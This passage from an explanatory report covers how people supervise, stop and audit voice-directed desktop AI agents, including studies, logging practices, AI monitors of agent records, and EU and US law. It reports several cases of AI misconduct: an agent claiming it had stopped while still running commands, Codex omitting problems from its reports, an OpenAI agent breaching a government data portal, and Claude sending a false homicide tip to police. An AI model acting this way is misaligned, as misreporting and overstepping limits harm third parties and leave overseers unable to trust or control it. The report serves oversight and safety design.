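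When the user returns to the agent's window, Sidekick plays a spoken summary with a visual replay of what the agent did, and the agent stays paused until the summary ends. If the user keeps watching, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud, marks each click on the screen and adds sound effects for clicking and typing.

Thirty people with an average age of 22.6 tested it in eight-minute sessions. They solved two-digit sums while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been told to make two mistakes in each column, copied scores into a spreadsheet. Participants gained one point for each correct sum and lost one for each wrong sum. They gained three points for each correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for each wrong one. Each participant completed two sessions alone and two with each of three displays. The table gives adjusted averages.

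| Display | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Spreadsheet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 115.2 | – | – |
| Chat window | 148.4 | 78.9 | 2.51 |
| Chat and a small text window | 138.6 | 68.9 | 2.32 |
| Sidekick | 162.4 | 98.4 | 1.31 |

Sidekick users left about half as many errors in the spreadsheet as people with only the chat window. The improvement in spreadsheet scores was statistically significant, but their lead in total score was not (p = 0.079). They didn't check on the agent significantly more often or for longer, and they did no worse at arithmetic. The small text window was no better than chat alone. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

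The colours mainly show when an action fails, such as a click that changes nothing. If an agent enters the wrong date in a booking form without any action failing, the window might stay green. The replay was probably more useful for catching that kind of mistake, although the study tested all of Sidekick's features together. Some participants found the display distracting, and one preferred the plain chat because it was simpler.

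People at home may also check less carefully than these participants did. In pilot tests with smaller penalties, participants overlooked the agent's errors, so Chang and colleagues raised the penalty to 12 points. They tested only one agent doing one task. For several agents, they suggest a combined display that highlights conflicts, but they haven't tested it.

### What people miss when they watch an agent

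Some websites use *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) tested whether a person watching an agent would catch them. They built imitation websites with 16 dark patterns, one per site. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. The researchers counted letting a recording continue as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

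Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they watched Operator. They did better when watching on ten designs, the same on four and worse on two. The paper's count of 14 improvements includes the four ties. The table shows six of the designs.

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while watching | Operator without a supervisor |
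|---|---|---|---|
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |

In the first part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the designs without help and stopped to ask about the other five. When people supervised it, nearly all the failures were on those five. Part of the improvement therefore came from Operator, and failures often resulted from the person's decision. Many participants, for example, thought it was normal for a website to require an account.

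Watching the agent also seemed to narrow people's attention to the path it chose, which Tang and colleagues call *attentional tunnelling*. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, this gap could be chance, so the interviews are better evidence. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent made its choices.

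A traveller who watches an agent select the 18:10 flight could similarly overlook a cheaper one at 17:00. As a remedy, a participant suggested that the agent show its top three choices before it picks one.

The study used a 2025 agent, and only about 11 people saw each design in each condition. They watched recorded video, so they couldn't redirect the agent. A better display also won't necessarily improve people's judgment. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence.

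### Four meanings of "stop"

Suppose the voice model is describing hotels while one agent changes the flight and another writes notes. If the traveller says "stop", they could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Queued clicks and running code | Background threads | Actions already sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop talking | Continue | Continue | No change |
| Stop this task | Discard the clicks and end the code | Stop the task's own helpers and anything waiting for its result | Check whether they went through |
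| Stop every agent | Discard and end all of them | Stop all, and start no new ones | Check each one |
| Undo the last action | Hold | Hold any that depend on the action | Reverse if possible |

An agent's speech is the easiest thing to stop, but stopping it may not stop the work. Interrupting GPT-Live, for example, leaves the delegated work running. *Interrupt the agent*, Agora's documentation for a voice-agent platform, also uses "interrupt" narrowly, for a command that stops an agent from talking and thinking. An application would need its own way to cancel a purchase that the agent had started through another service.

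To stop a task, the software has to clear any queued actions. OpenAI says that with its computer tool, the model can return a list of actions, which the application runs in order before taking the next screenshot. If the list is "select Tuesday, accept the terms, click Pay" and the traveller says "stop" after the first action, the application itself must discard the other two. Otherwise, the agent will pay before the model gets another turn. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write code instead, and a single call can then contain many actions and loops. To interrupt that call, the application has to end the code partway through and find out which actions it has completed.

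To stop every agent, a stop command must reach each thread, including those waiting for approval, because a later "yes" could otherwise restart one. The coordinator must also hold back tasks that haven't started.

Interrupting the agent doesn't cancel a request that the computer has already sent. For example, if an airline has received a payment, closing the browser doesn't cancel it. The agent should check the booking before telling the traveller whether the "stop" came in time.

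When the meaning of "stop" is unclear, the safest response is for the system to stop talking, pause every agent and ask which one the user meant. An unnecessary pause usually wastes only a few seconds, while a missed "stop" can result in an unwanted ticket purchase. For the same reason, a system could let anyone in the room pause the agents but let only the user restart them.

Stopping the agent immediately can do harm if it separates two steps that belong together. If the agent stops after cancelling the traveller's Wednesday flight but before booking the Tuesday one, the traveller has no flight. Where the airline allows it, the agent should book the new seat before cancelling the old one. Otherwise, it should tell the traveller exactly where it stopped.

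### Saying "stopped" without stopping

A model can write that it has stopped while its software keeps running. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, an agent wrote "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction," then started a new task and kept running commands. A reply called this a critical bug and suggested closing the terminal by hand or restarting Cursor. A reply in another thread, *Cursor won't stop sometimes*, called it a known issue that the team was working to fix. Two forum threads don't show how often this happened, and Cursor may have fixed it since.

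A voice agent can also understate what its system can do. In *The Tool Voice Bob Didn't Know He Had*, a developer describes a voice agent that told callers it couldn't observe or cancel its background task. The program was already tracking every task and could cancel one with a single command, but the developer hadn't given the voice model access to it.

A stop control should therefore act on the running software directly, without relying on the model to comply.

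### Touching the keyboard or ending the call

*Takeover* means that the user stops an agent and resumes direct control of the computer. Claude Code displays a notification that pressing Esc will stop Claude. According to Anthropic, the key works from any application, aborts the current action immediately and brings back the applications that Claude had hidden. But the session keeps its lock on the screen until the user exits the session, so another Claude session can't take over the work.

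When Claude works in the background, it waits for a pause in the user's typing, so a user who types briefly to interrupt it may only delay it.

On a Mac, Codex can work in the background, so typing doesn't necessarily mean the user wants it to stop. They may just be writing an email in another application. On Windows, Codex takes over the active desktop (jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026)), so the user's clicks could easily interfere with the agent's. OpenAI says users can stop Codex or take over at any time, but its May guide describes an automatic response to keyboard or pointer input only for locked use.

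Ending a voice call doesn't reliably stop a task. On the web and on phones, a running Work task can continue in text after the user hangs up, according to OpenAI. The company doesn't say in its help pages whether this also applies on the desktop. A call can also end against the user's wishes because of a usage limit, a time limit or a conversation that has grown too long (OpenAI). Someone directing agents from another room could then be unable to stop them by voice, so they should know where the on-screen control is before they walk away.

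### Pausing, redirecting and rolling back

A pause keeps the agent's context so that it can continue later. The interface in Chang and colleagues' study had one button for pausing and another, "RESET", that restarted the agent without its context. Redirection changes the task but keeps the useful work already done, for example when the traveller says "keep looking, but only at morning flights".

After a pause or a takeover, the agent's last screenshot may be out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that even a short delay can lead an agent to act on something that has changed since it checked. If the traveller took over to choose an aisle seat, the agent should look at the page again before continuing, or it may undo that choice.

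*Rollback* restores an earlier state. It works best for files that the system copied before the agent began. An application's "undo" command is riskier when the user and the agent are editing the same document, because it may remove the user's latest sentence and leave the agent's change in place. The phrase "undo that" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one click or a whole booking, and another agent may have made a more recent change.

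Once someone has read an email, the agent can't take it back and can only send a correction. Similarly, if it has bought a ticket, it can only ask the airline for a refund. The agent should say exactly what it has done. If it says "I've undone it" when it has only asked for a refund, the traveller won't know to follow up the request.

### Do agents adapt and resume correctly?

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test built from 165 tasks on imitation websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. A simulated user interrupted each task partway through, usually after 60% of the steps in the agent's original run, to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail.

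When a requirement was added partway through a task, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed about 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the addition. Mistral Large 3, the weakest, completed about 22%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Opus did about as well when the interruption was a correction. Tasks in which a detail was withdrawn were a weaker test, because agents often reached the right answer without being told of the change.

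These scores also reflect how hard the tasks were. The main comparison was with agents that never received the change, rather than with agents that had the complete request from the start. The models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. Similarly, an agent asked to change a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday could reply "Wednesday, got it" but leave Tuesday selected on the airline's page.

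When a user changes a request by voice, the voice model also has to relay the change to the agent. This was a weak point for GPT-Live in He and colleagues' small test of withdrawn requests. InterruptBench sent its changes directly to the agent as text, so it doesn't measure how reliably a voice model relays them.

It also doesn't test a plain "stop". No published benchmark appears to measure how long a computer-use agent takes to halt, or how many more actions it completes first. Resuming interrupted work has had little testing either. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) describes a test in which an agent suspends a route, carries out an inserted task and resumes the route from wherever it has ended up. But the agent in that test moves through physical spaces, where it can usually find its way back if it loses its place.

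An agent that resumes from the wrong place can repeat an action that should happen only once. If the traveller says "stop" just after the agent clicks "Pay" and before the confirmation page loads, the agent may have no record that the payment succeeded. When the traveller says "carry on", the agent should check for a new booking before clicking "Pay" again.

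## Records of what was said and done

If the traveller says "stop" just as a payment goes through, they can check the airline's website for a new booking, but it won't show why the agent chose that flight or whether the traveller agreed to it. To find that out, the traveller needs an *audit trail*, a lasting record that links what the user asked for and approved to what each agent did.

### What the record has to show

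Suppose the traveller notices the Tuesday ticket a few days later and is sure they asked to keep the Wednesday flight. Someone else in the room may have spoken. The voice model may have misheard, or heard correctly and passed on the wrong task. The booking worker may have clicked the wrong flight, or relied on an approval that the traveller gave for something else. Each of these would produce the same ticket, so the traveller can't tell from the ticket which one happened.

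The record therefore has to show who spoke, what the system heard, how it interpreted the words, which agent acted, under which permission, what the user approved, and what changed. In the sample log below, every entry carries the identifier F-208, and the last column lists the earlier entries that each entry depends on.

| F-208 | Time | Event | Details | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:14:02 | Request heard | "Rebook the flight if it clashes with a meeting." Laptop microphone, speaker not verified, audio clip saved | – |
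| 2 | 9:14:05 | Task delegated | Change the Wednesday flight only if it clashes with a meeting. No limit on fare or time | 1 |
| 3 | 9:14:06 | Worker started | Booking worker, thread 3. May use the airline's website, needs approval to pay | 2 |
| 4 | 9:19:40 | Clash found | Flight lands at 9:40, client meeting at 10:20. Links to the airline's email and the calendar entry | 2 |
| 5 | 9:21:10 | Approval requested | Tuesday 12 January, 18:10, $85 to the card ending 4417, no refund. Exact wording saved | 3, 4 |
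| 6 | 9:21:48 | Approval received | "Change to Tuesday for eighty-five dollars." Audio clip saved, fingerprint matched | 5 |
| 7 | 9:22:15 | Payment sent | Booking worker clicked "Pay". Screenshots from before and after | 6 |
| 8 | 9:22:31 | Booking changed | Airline's confirmation number, Tuesday seat issued, Wednesday seat cancelled | 7 |

The traveller can work backwards from the ticket to the payment, then to the approval and a few seconds of audio. If the clip in entry 1 contains a "don't" that is missing from the text, the voice model made a transcription error. If the text is right but entry 2 describes a different task, the error occurred when the task was delegated. Entry 6 is better evidence of who spoke than entry 1 because it includes a fingerprint, although this shows only who touched the sensor.

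GPT-Live already gives each delegated task an identifier, which covers the middle of this chain. The airline's confirmation number comes from another company, so the user's software has to store it with the task identifier. The log should also include refused approvals, blocked actions and every "stop" command, with times accurate enough to show whether the click on "Pay" came before the "stop".

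### What ChatGPT keeps of a conversation

ChatGPT adds a transcript to the chat after a voice conversation. OpenAI warns that the transcript isn't verbatim and may not match what either side said, especially with overlapping speech, background noise or a fast conversation. A voice model is also more likely to mishear in those conditions, so the transcript may be least reliable when the traveller most needs it.

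The audio could settle the question, but OpenAI keeps clips for only 30 days. If the traveller books in January for a March trip, they may not notice a misheard date until after OpenAI has deleted the clip. An employer may also be legally required to keep some records for longer.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI deletes the chat's clips within 30 days, and the user can't reverse this. OpenAI keeps clips that it needs for security, safety or legal reasons. It may also keep clips that the user had already agreed to share for training, if it has since separated them from the user's account. Archiving a chat only removes it from the sidebar. Someone who deletes old chats to tidy up could lose their best evidence of what they said.

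### What Codex logs

Companies can have Codex send a running log of its work to their own monitoring systems. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March 2026, this feature is off by default. When it is on, Codex logs the model, sandbox and approval settings at the start of each conversation. It then logs each decision to approve or deny a tool, whether the tool succeeded, and a snippet of the tool's output.

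By default, however, the log records the length of the user's prompt but not its text. An investigator could see that someone approved a tool but not what they had asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends keeping this default unless company policy explicitly allows prompt storage, because prompts can contain source code and sensitive data.

The log also labels each approval as coming from the configuration or the user. Neither label fits an automated reviewer such as Auto-review very well, and a company needs to distinguish the reviewer's decisions from a person's. OpenAI's list of typical events doesn't mention automated reviews or individual clicks, but it predates the release of Auto-review and computer use in Codex. Newer versions may well log both reviews and clicks. A company that relies on these logs could have an agent make a test booking and check what the log records.

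Codex can also save session transcripts on the user's computer, normally inside the home folder. The bug that wiped users' home folders would presumably have deleted these transcripts too. A copy on another machine would survive, but if the command-line version of Codex has no network access, the company has to make an exception to let the log leave the computer.

An agent's actions on the screen are harder to reconstruct than its commands or file edits. Codex's review pane can miss changes made through desktop applications, and a change to an online calendar may never appear there. Screenshots could fill this gap. OpenAI applies the user's ChatGPT data controls to them, but its guide to computer use doesn't give a retention period.

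### Why an agent's own summary is weak evidence

A traveller who comes back from lunch is more likely to read the agent's closing message than a log. But the model that did the work also wrote the message, so if it misread a date at the start, it will probably repeat the mistake there. Even a message that is entirely true can leave out a choice the traveller would have wanted to know about.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes five research tasks in which Codex failed to disclose an important problem to the user. In one, its tests of an online service passed because they reused a saved response, so it had never tested the live connection. In another, data reserved for checking a model had leaked into the model's training, which made its score look better. The researchers then added software that made Codex review its plans, changes and results against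 the evidence, and it disclosed the problem in all five cases. Five cases are too few to show how often agents leave out such problems. An AI agent booking travel could make a mistake like the first one if it reported that seats were available after reading a page it had saved that morning.

A record is stronger evidence if the agent doesn't write it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes placing a separate software layer between agents and the tools, data and other agents they use. The layer enforces the rules and produces the audit events, so neither depends on the agents behaving well. In the sample log, entry 7 should come from the software that carried out the click, and entry 8 from the airline's confirmation.

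The airline's email and the card statement are also independent of the agent. But an agent with full access to the mailbox could archive the email before the traveller reads it, so it's safer to have confirmations sent to the traveller's phone as well.

### Can another model find the decisions that matter?

Few people will read a log with thousands of entries. Sun and colleagues tested whether a second AI model, which they call a monitor, could find the decisions that a user should check. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software-engineering examples.

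For the first set, the researchers deleted 484 rules from the descriptions of programming tasks and left the finished code unchanged. The monitor had to notice where the code made an important choice that the description no longer covered. One deleted rule covered how to score unanswered questions, a choice that could reverse a ranking.

In the second set, the descriptions stayed the same, but each example had five changes to its code. For instance, a program might accept an answer with a similar meaning when the description required an exact match. The existing tests still passed after every change, so the monitor had to compare the code's behaviour with the description.

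The third set is closest to the traveller's situation. It uses real sessions between people and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. In one session, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to identify the decision and cite the evidence without access to the objection.

Eight models acted as monitors, each working once from the original material and once with software that grouped related actions and evidence into a map. The table gives each score without the map, then with it. The first two scores run from 0 to 1, and the third is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

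| Monitor | Missing rules identified | Changed behaviour understood | Evidence found in real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.27 / 0.29 | 53% / 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 54% / 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 55% / 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 48% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 54% / 60% |
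| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 34% / 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 55% / 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 51% / 57% |

The map usually helped, but even the best monitors failed to cite the right evidence in about four out of ten real sessions. Ambiguous examples probably don't explain this, since two human reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. The models might do better with more reasoning, because the researchers switched it off for six of them and set it low for the other two.

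Monitors also did worse with longer records. Without the map, the share of sessions with correct evidence, averaged over three of the models, fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. With the map, the share in the longest third was 11 percentage points higher. The median session in that third had about 86,000 tokens, and four agents working all afternoon could easily produce more.

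These results may not apply to a personal desktop. Code and written commands are easier to search than screenshots. Also, every session in the third set contained a decision its user had objected to, while most of the traveller's sessions would not. A monitor could still help the traveller decide which parts of a log to read first.

### Two incidents found months later

Two incidents in 2026 show what can happen when nobody reads a record in time. Both occurred during AI companies' internal training or testing, and neither is known to have involved voice.

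On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

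OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. But Services Australia confirmed the security flaw only on 15 September, so other intruders could presumably have used it before then. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

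The second incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer.

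Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The police then found the tip in the website's own records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair, but a more convincing tip might have reached detectives and wasted their time for weeks before anyone could warn them.

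The Philadelphia case also shows why a log should include the agent's exact instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Claude therefore disobeyed only if a false police tip counts as destructive. Investigators with only a record of the form couldn't have told whether the model or its instructions were mainly at fault.

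A company can search its records and still miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's searches for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, led to three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

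Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The transcripts it searched may not have included the tip, but a search for break-ins could also easily miss a polite message in a web form.

A traveller has a far smaller log to check, and a wrong booking is easiest to fix soon after it is made. The system could send a one-line receipt to the traveller's phone after every payment, outgoing message or cancelled booking. Sending these receipts wouldn't depend on a monitor to judge which actions look suspicious.

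### How much to record

If an agent booked a flight, a reviewer could use continuous audio and video of the screen to answer almost any question about the booking. The recording would also include a colleague talking at the next desk, a client on a video call, the bank balance in another window and the passport number in the airline's form. Anyone who broke into the log would find all of this in one place.

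ChatGPT's older Standard voice mode deletes the audio right after transcribing it, unless the user has chosen to share recordings for training. Deletion protects privacy but leaves no recording to check the transcript against. OpenAI is retiring the mode on 11 December 2026.

The user can delete a chat or decide whether to share its audio clips for training, but a colleague or other bystander whose voice is in the background can't do either, and may not know that the clip exists. If the user shares clips, OpenAI's staff may review them to find out where ChatGPT misheard. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in a clip before using it for training.

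A reasonable compromise is to keep a detailed record for a short time and a much smaller one for longer. For the flight, the system could keep a record of the task, the approval, the payment and the airline's confirmation, with short audio clips of the request and the approval, until the traveller can no longer claim a refund. It could delete the screenshots and the rest of the audio after a month. A few seconds of speech are much less likely to include a bystander than an hour of recording.

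The system could delete the evidence of an early mistake. If a worker read the wrong time zone in the airline's email, the approval and payment would look correct, and the error would be in entry 4. The smaller record should so include the facts behind each consequential action, with links to the original email and calendar entry. Links expose less information than copies, but they stop working if someone deletes the email.

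At work, an audit trail of spoken instructions is also a recording of employees. A company could let only people investigating a particular problem listen to the audio, and log each time they play a clip. Employees should be able to see the same record, since they may need it to show that they never approved a particular ticket.

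## What the law requires

Most of the safeguards in these products are company policy. OpenAI chose to refuse spoken approval on phones and to keep audio clips for 30 days, and it could change either rule at any time. It has to follow the law, but most of the relevant laws were written before talking desktop agents existed. Regulators also publish guidance on how they read a law, but it doesn't bind the courts. For example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the AI Act means.

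### When a desktop assistant counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. They include safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, and systems with uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, even for an assistant that also does unlisted tasks such as rebooking flights, searching an inbox and writing meeting notes.

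Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the developer sets through its instructions, advertising and terms of service. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them.

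As of October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies allowed automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and education only with human review. But the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. If the final guidelines keep this approach, ChatGPT could count as high-risk even though most of its users only want help with email and travel.

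An employer can also make an ordinary assistant high-risk by changing its intended purpose to screening job applicants. The employer then takes on the duties of a developer. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid this, because the draft guidelines assess a multi-agent system as a whole (Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*). The Act exempts some minor tasks that don't significantly influence a decision. But according to the law firm PLMJ, the guidelines deny this exemption to a tool that is part of a larger system if the system's combined results influence individual decisions in a high-risk use. An agent that only copies applicants' qualifications into a table would therefore not be exempt if another agent in the system ranks the applicants.

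These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that, but developers change these products so often that few would stay exempt for long.

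### Logs, oversight and a stop button

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the Article doesn't list what each entry must contain, so a log could comply without including what the user said.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. These people must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". For an agent that rebooks flights, that would presumably rule out stopping after it has cancelled the old flight but before it has booked the new one. The Article sets no time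 limit for stopping and doesn't require a person to approve each action, although it does require two people to verify some identifications made by remote biometric systems, such as face recognition.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version before the July amendments, applies to deployers, meaning organisations or professionals that use the system. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

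Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. An employer whose log contains a transcript may therefore meet this duty even if OpenAI deletes the audio from its own servers after 30 days.

Someone who uses an agent at home isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A freelancer who uses one to book a flight to meet a client is acting professionally, so they are a deployer. If the traveller is an employee, the employer is the deployer.

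Employers must already take measures to support *AI literacy*, whatever the system's risk level. This means that staff know enough about the AI they use to make informed decisions. Before July, the Act required employers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. An employer could start by teaching staff the difference between stopping the agent's speech and stopping its work.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

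Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers systems that aren't high-risk. If a system interacts directly with people, its developers must design it so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The traveller knows that ChatGPT is AI, but a hotel clerk who gets a call from the traveller's agent may not know the caller is AI.

The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents, but the Commission's guidelines do. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that an agent acting autonomously should also disclose whom it is acting for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. In a voice conversation, the notice can be spoken, but calling the agent an "assistant" isn't clear enough. The law firm Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* notes that this guidance also covers agents in a multi-agent system.

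In the work trip example, whether the duty applies depends largely on who sends and who receives each message. The duty doesn't apply when the agent fills in a form that the airline's software processes, because no person is involved. It probably doesn't apply if the agent drafts an email that the traveller reads and sends, because the traveller is communicating with the client. If the agent exchanges messages with the client to find a new meeting time, it should identify itself and name the traveller. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* lists scheduling appointments and handling correspondence among the tasks that the guidelines cover.

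This duty falls on the developer, so it applies even when the user is a private person. Developers must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic content, including speech. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

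### Paying for the flight in the EU

EU payment law comes closer than the AI Act to regulating confirmation. The second Payment Services Directive, which the EU is replacing, requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). A voice could count as the third, but a spoken "yes" would not be enough by itself.

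A 2018 regulation ties the authentication of an online payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must be able to see both, and the bank's authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. If the traveller approves $85 to the airline on a European card and the fare rises to $140, the bank needs a new authentication. It would also need one if the agent paid a fake travel site instead of the airline.

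However, the code isn't tied to the date of the flight. If the agent selects Wednesday instead of Tuesday at the same price, the amount and payee are still correct, so the payment goes through. The bank can also skip authentication in some cases, including many payments of up to €30, payments to a payee on the customer's trusted list, and larger payments that it judges to be low-risk. An $85 payment might therefore go through without authentication.

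The rules also assume that the person, not the agent, completes the authentication. An agent with access to the traveller's text messages could read the bank's code and enter it, and the traveller might then find it hard to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Keeping these codes on a device that the agent can't reach is safer. The European Accessibility Act gives people with disabilities some protection by requiring consumer banks to make their authentication methods accessible.

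A traveller who buys the wrong ticket can't rely on the EU's usual 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase, because it doesn't cover passenger transport.

### Whose mistake was the ticket?

In the United States, an agent can commit its user to a contract. The main source for this rule is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It applies only in states that have enacted it, and every state except New York has, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

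UETA defines an *electronic agent* as an automated means of acting without a person's review, and its official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing, and an agent can also make a contract with a person. The traveller therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that they never saw the airline's terms.

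A spoken approval can also have legal force, because UETA's definition of an electronic signature includes a sound that a person adopts with the intent to sign. If a traveller says "Change to Tuesday for eighty-five dollars", the words could well qualify. A "yeah" murmured in the middle of the agent's sentence probably wouldn't. Section 9 attributes a record to a person only if it was that person's act, which matters if a colleague said the words. A fingerprint or other security check can be evidence of whether it was the traveller who approved the change.

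Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake only if they made it while dealing with another person's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, follow instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. The table applies these conditions to the flight.

| Who made the mistake | Example | Can the traveller undo the purchase under this rule? |
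|---|---|---|
| Traveller, on the airline's website | Clicks 13 January instead of 12 | Yes, if the site gave no chance to correct it and the other conditions are met |
| Traveller, speaking to their own agent | Says "Wednesday" but means "Tuesday" | Probably not, because the airline's software played no part in the slip |
| Traveller's agent | Mishears the day or clicks the wrong flight | No, according to the official comments |
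| Airline's software | Turns a correct Tuesday order into a Wednesday one | No, but the traveller has a strong case under ordinary contract law |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads section 10 more generously, suggesting that users may be able to avoid purchases made by their AI agents if the agents' developers didn't provide a way to prevent or correct errors. But the comments treat an electronic agent's own error as a "system error", which is governed by the parties' contract and the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. The comments aren't binding and date from 1999, so a court could take a different view of modern agents. They also mention the possibility of software that learns and acts autonomously, and suggest that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent in light of those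 abilities.

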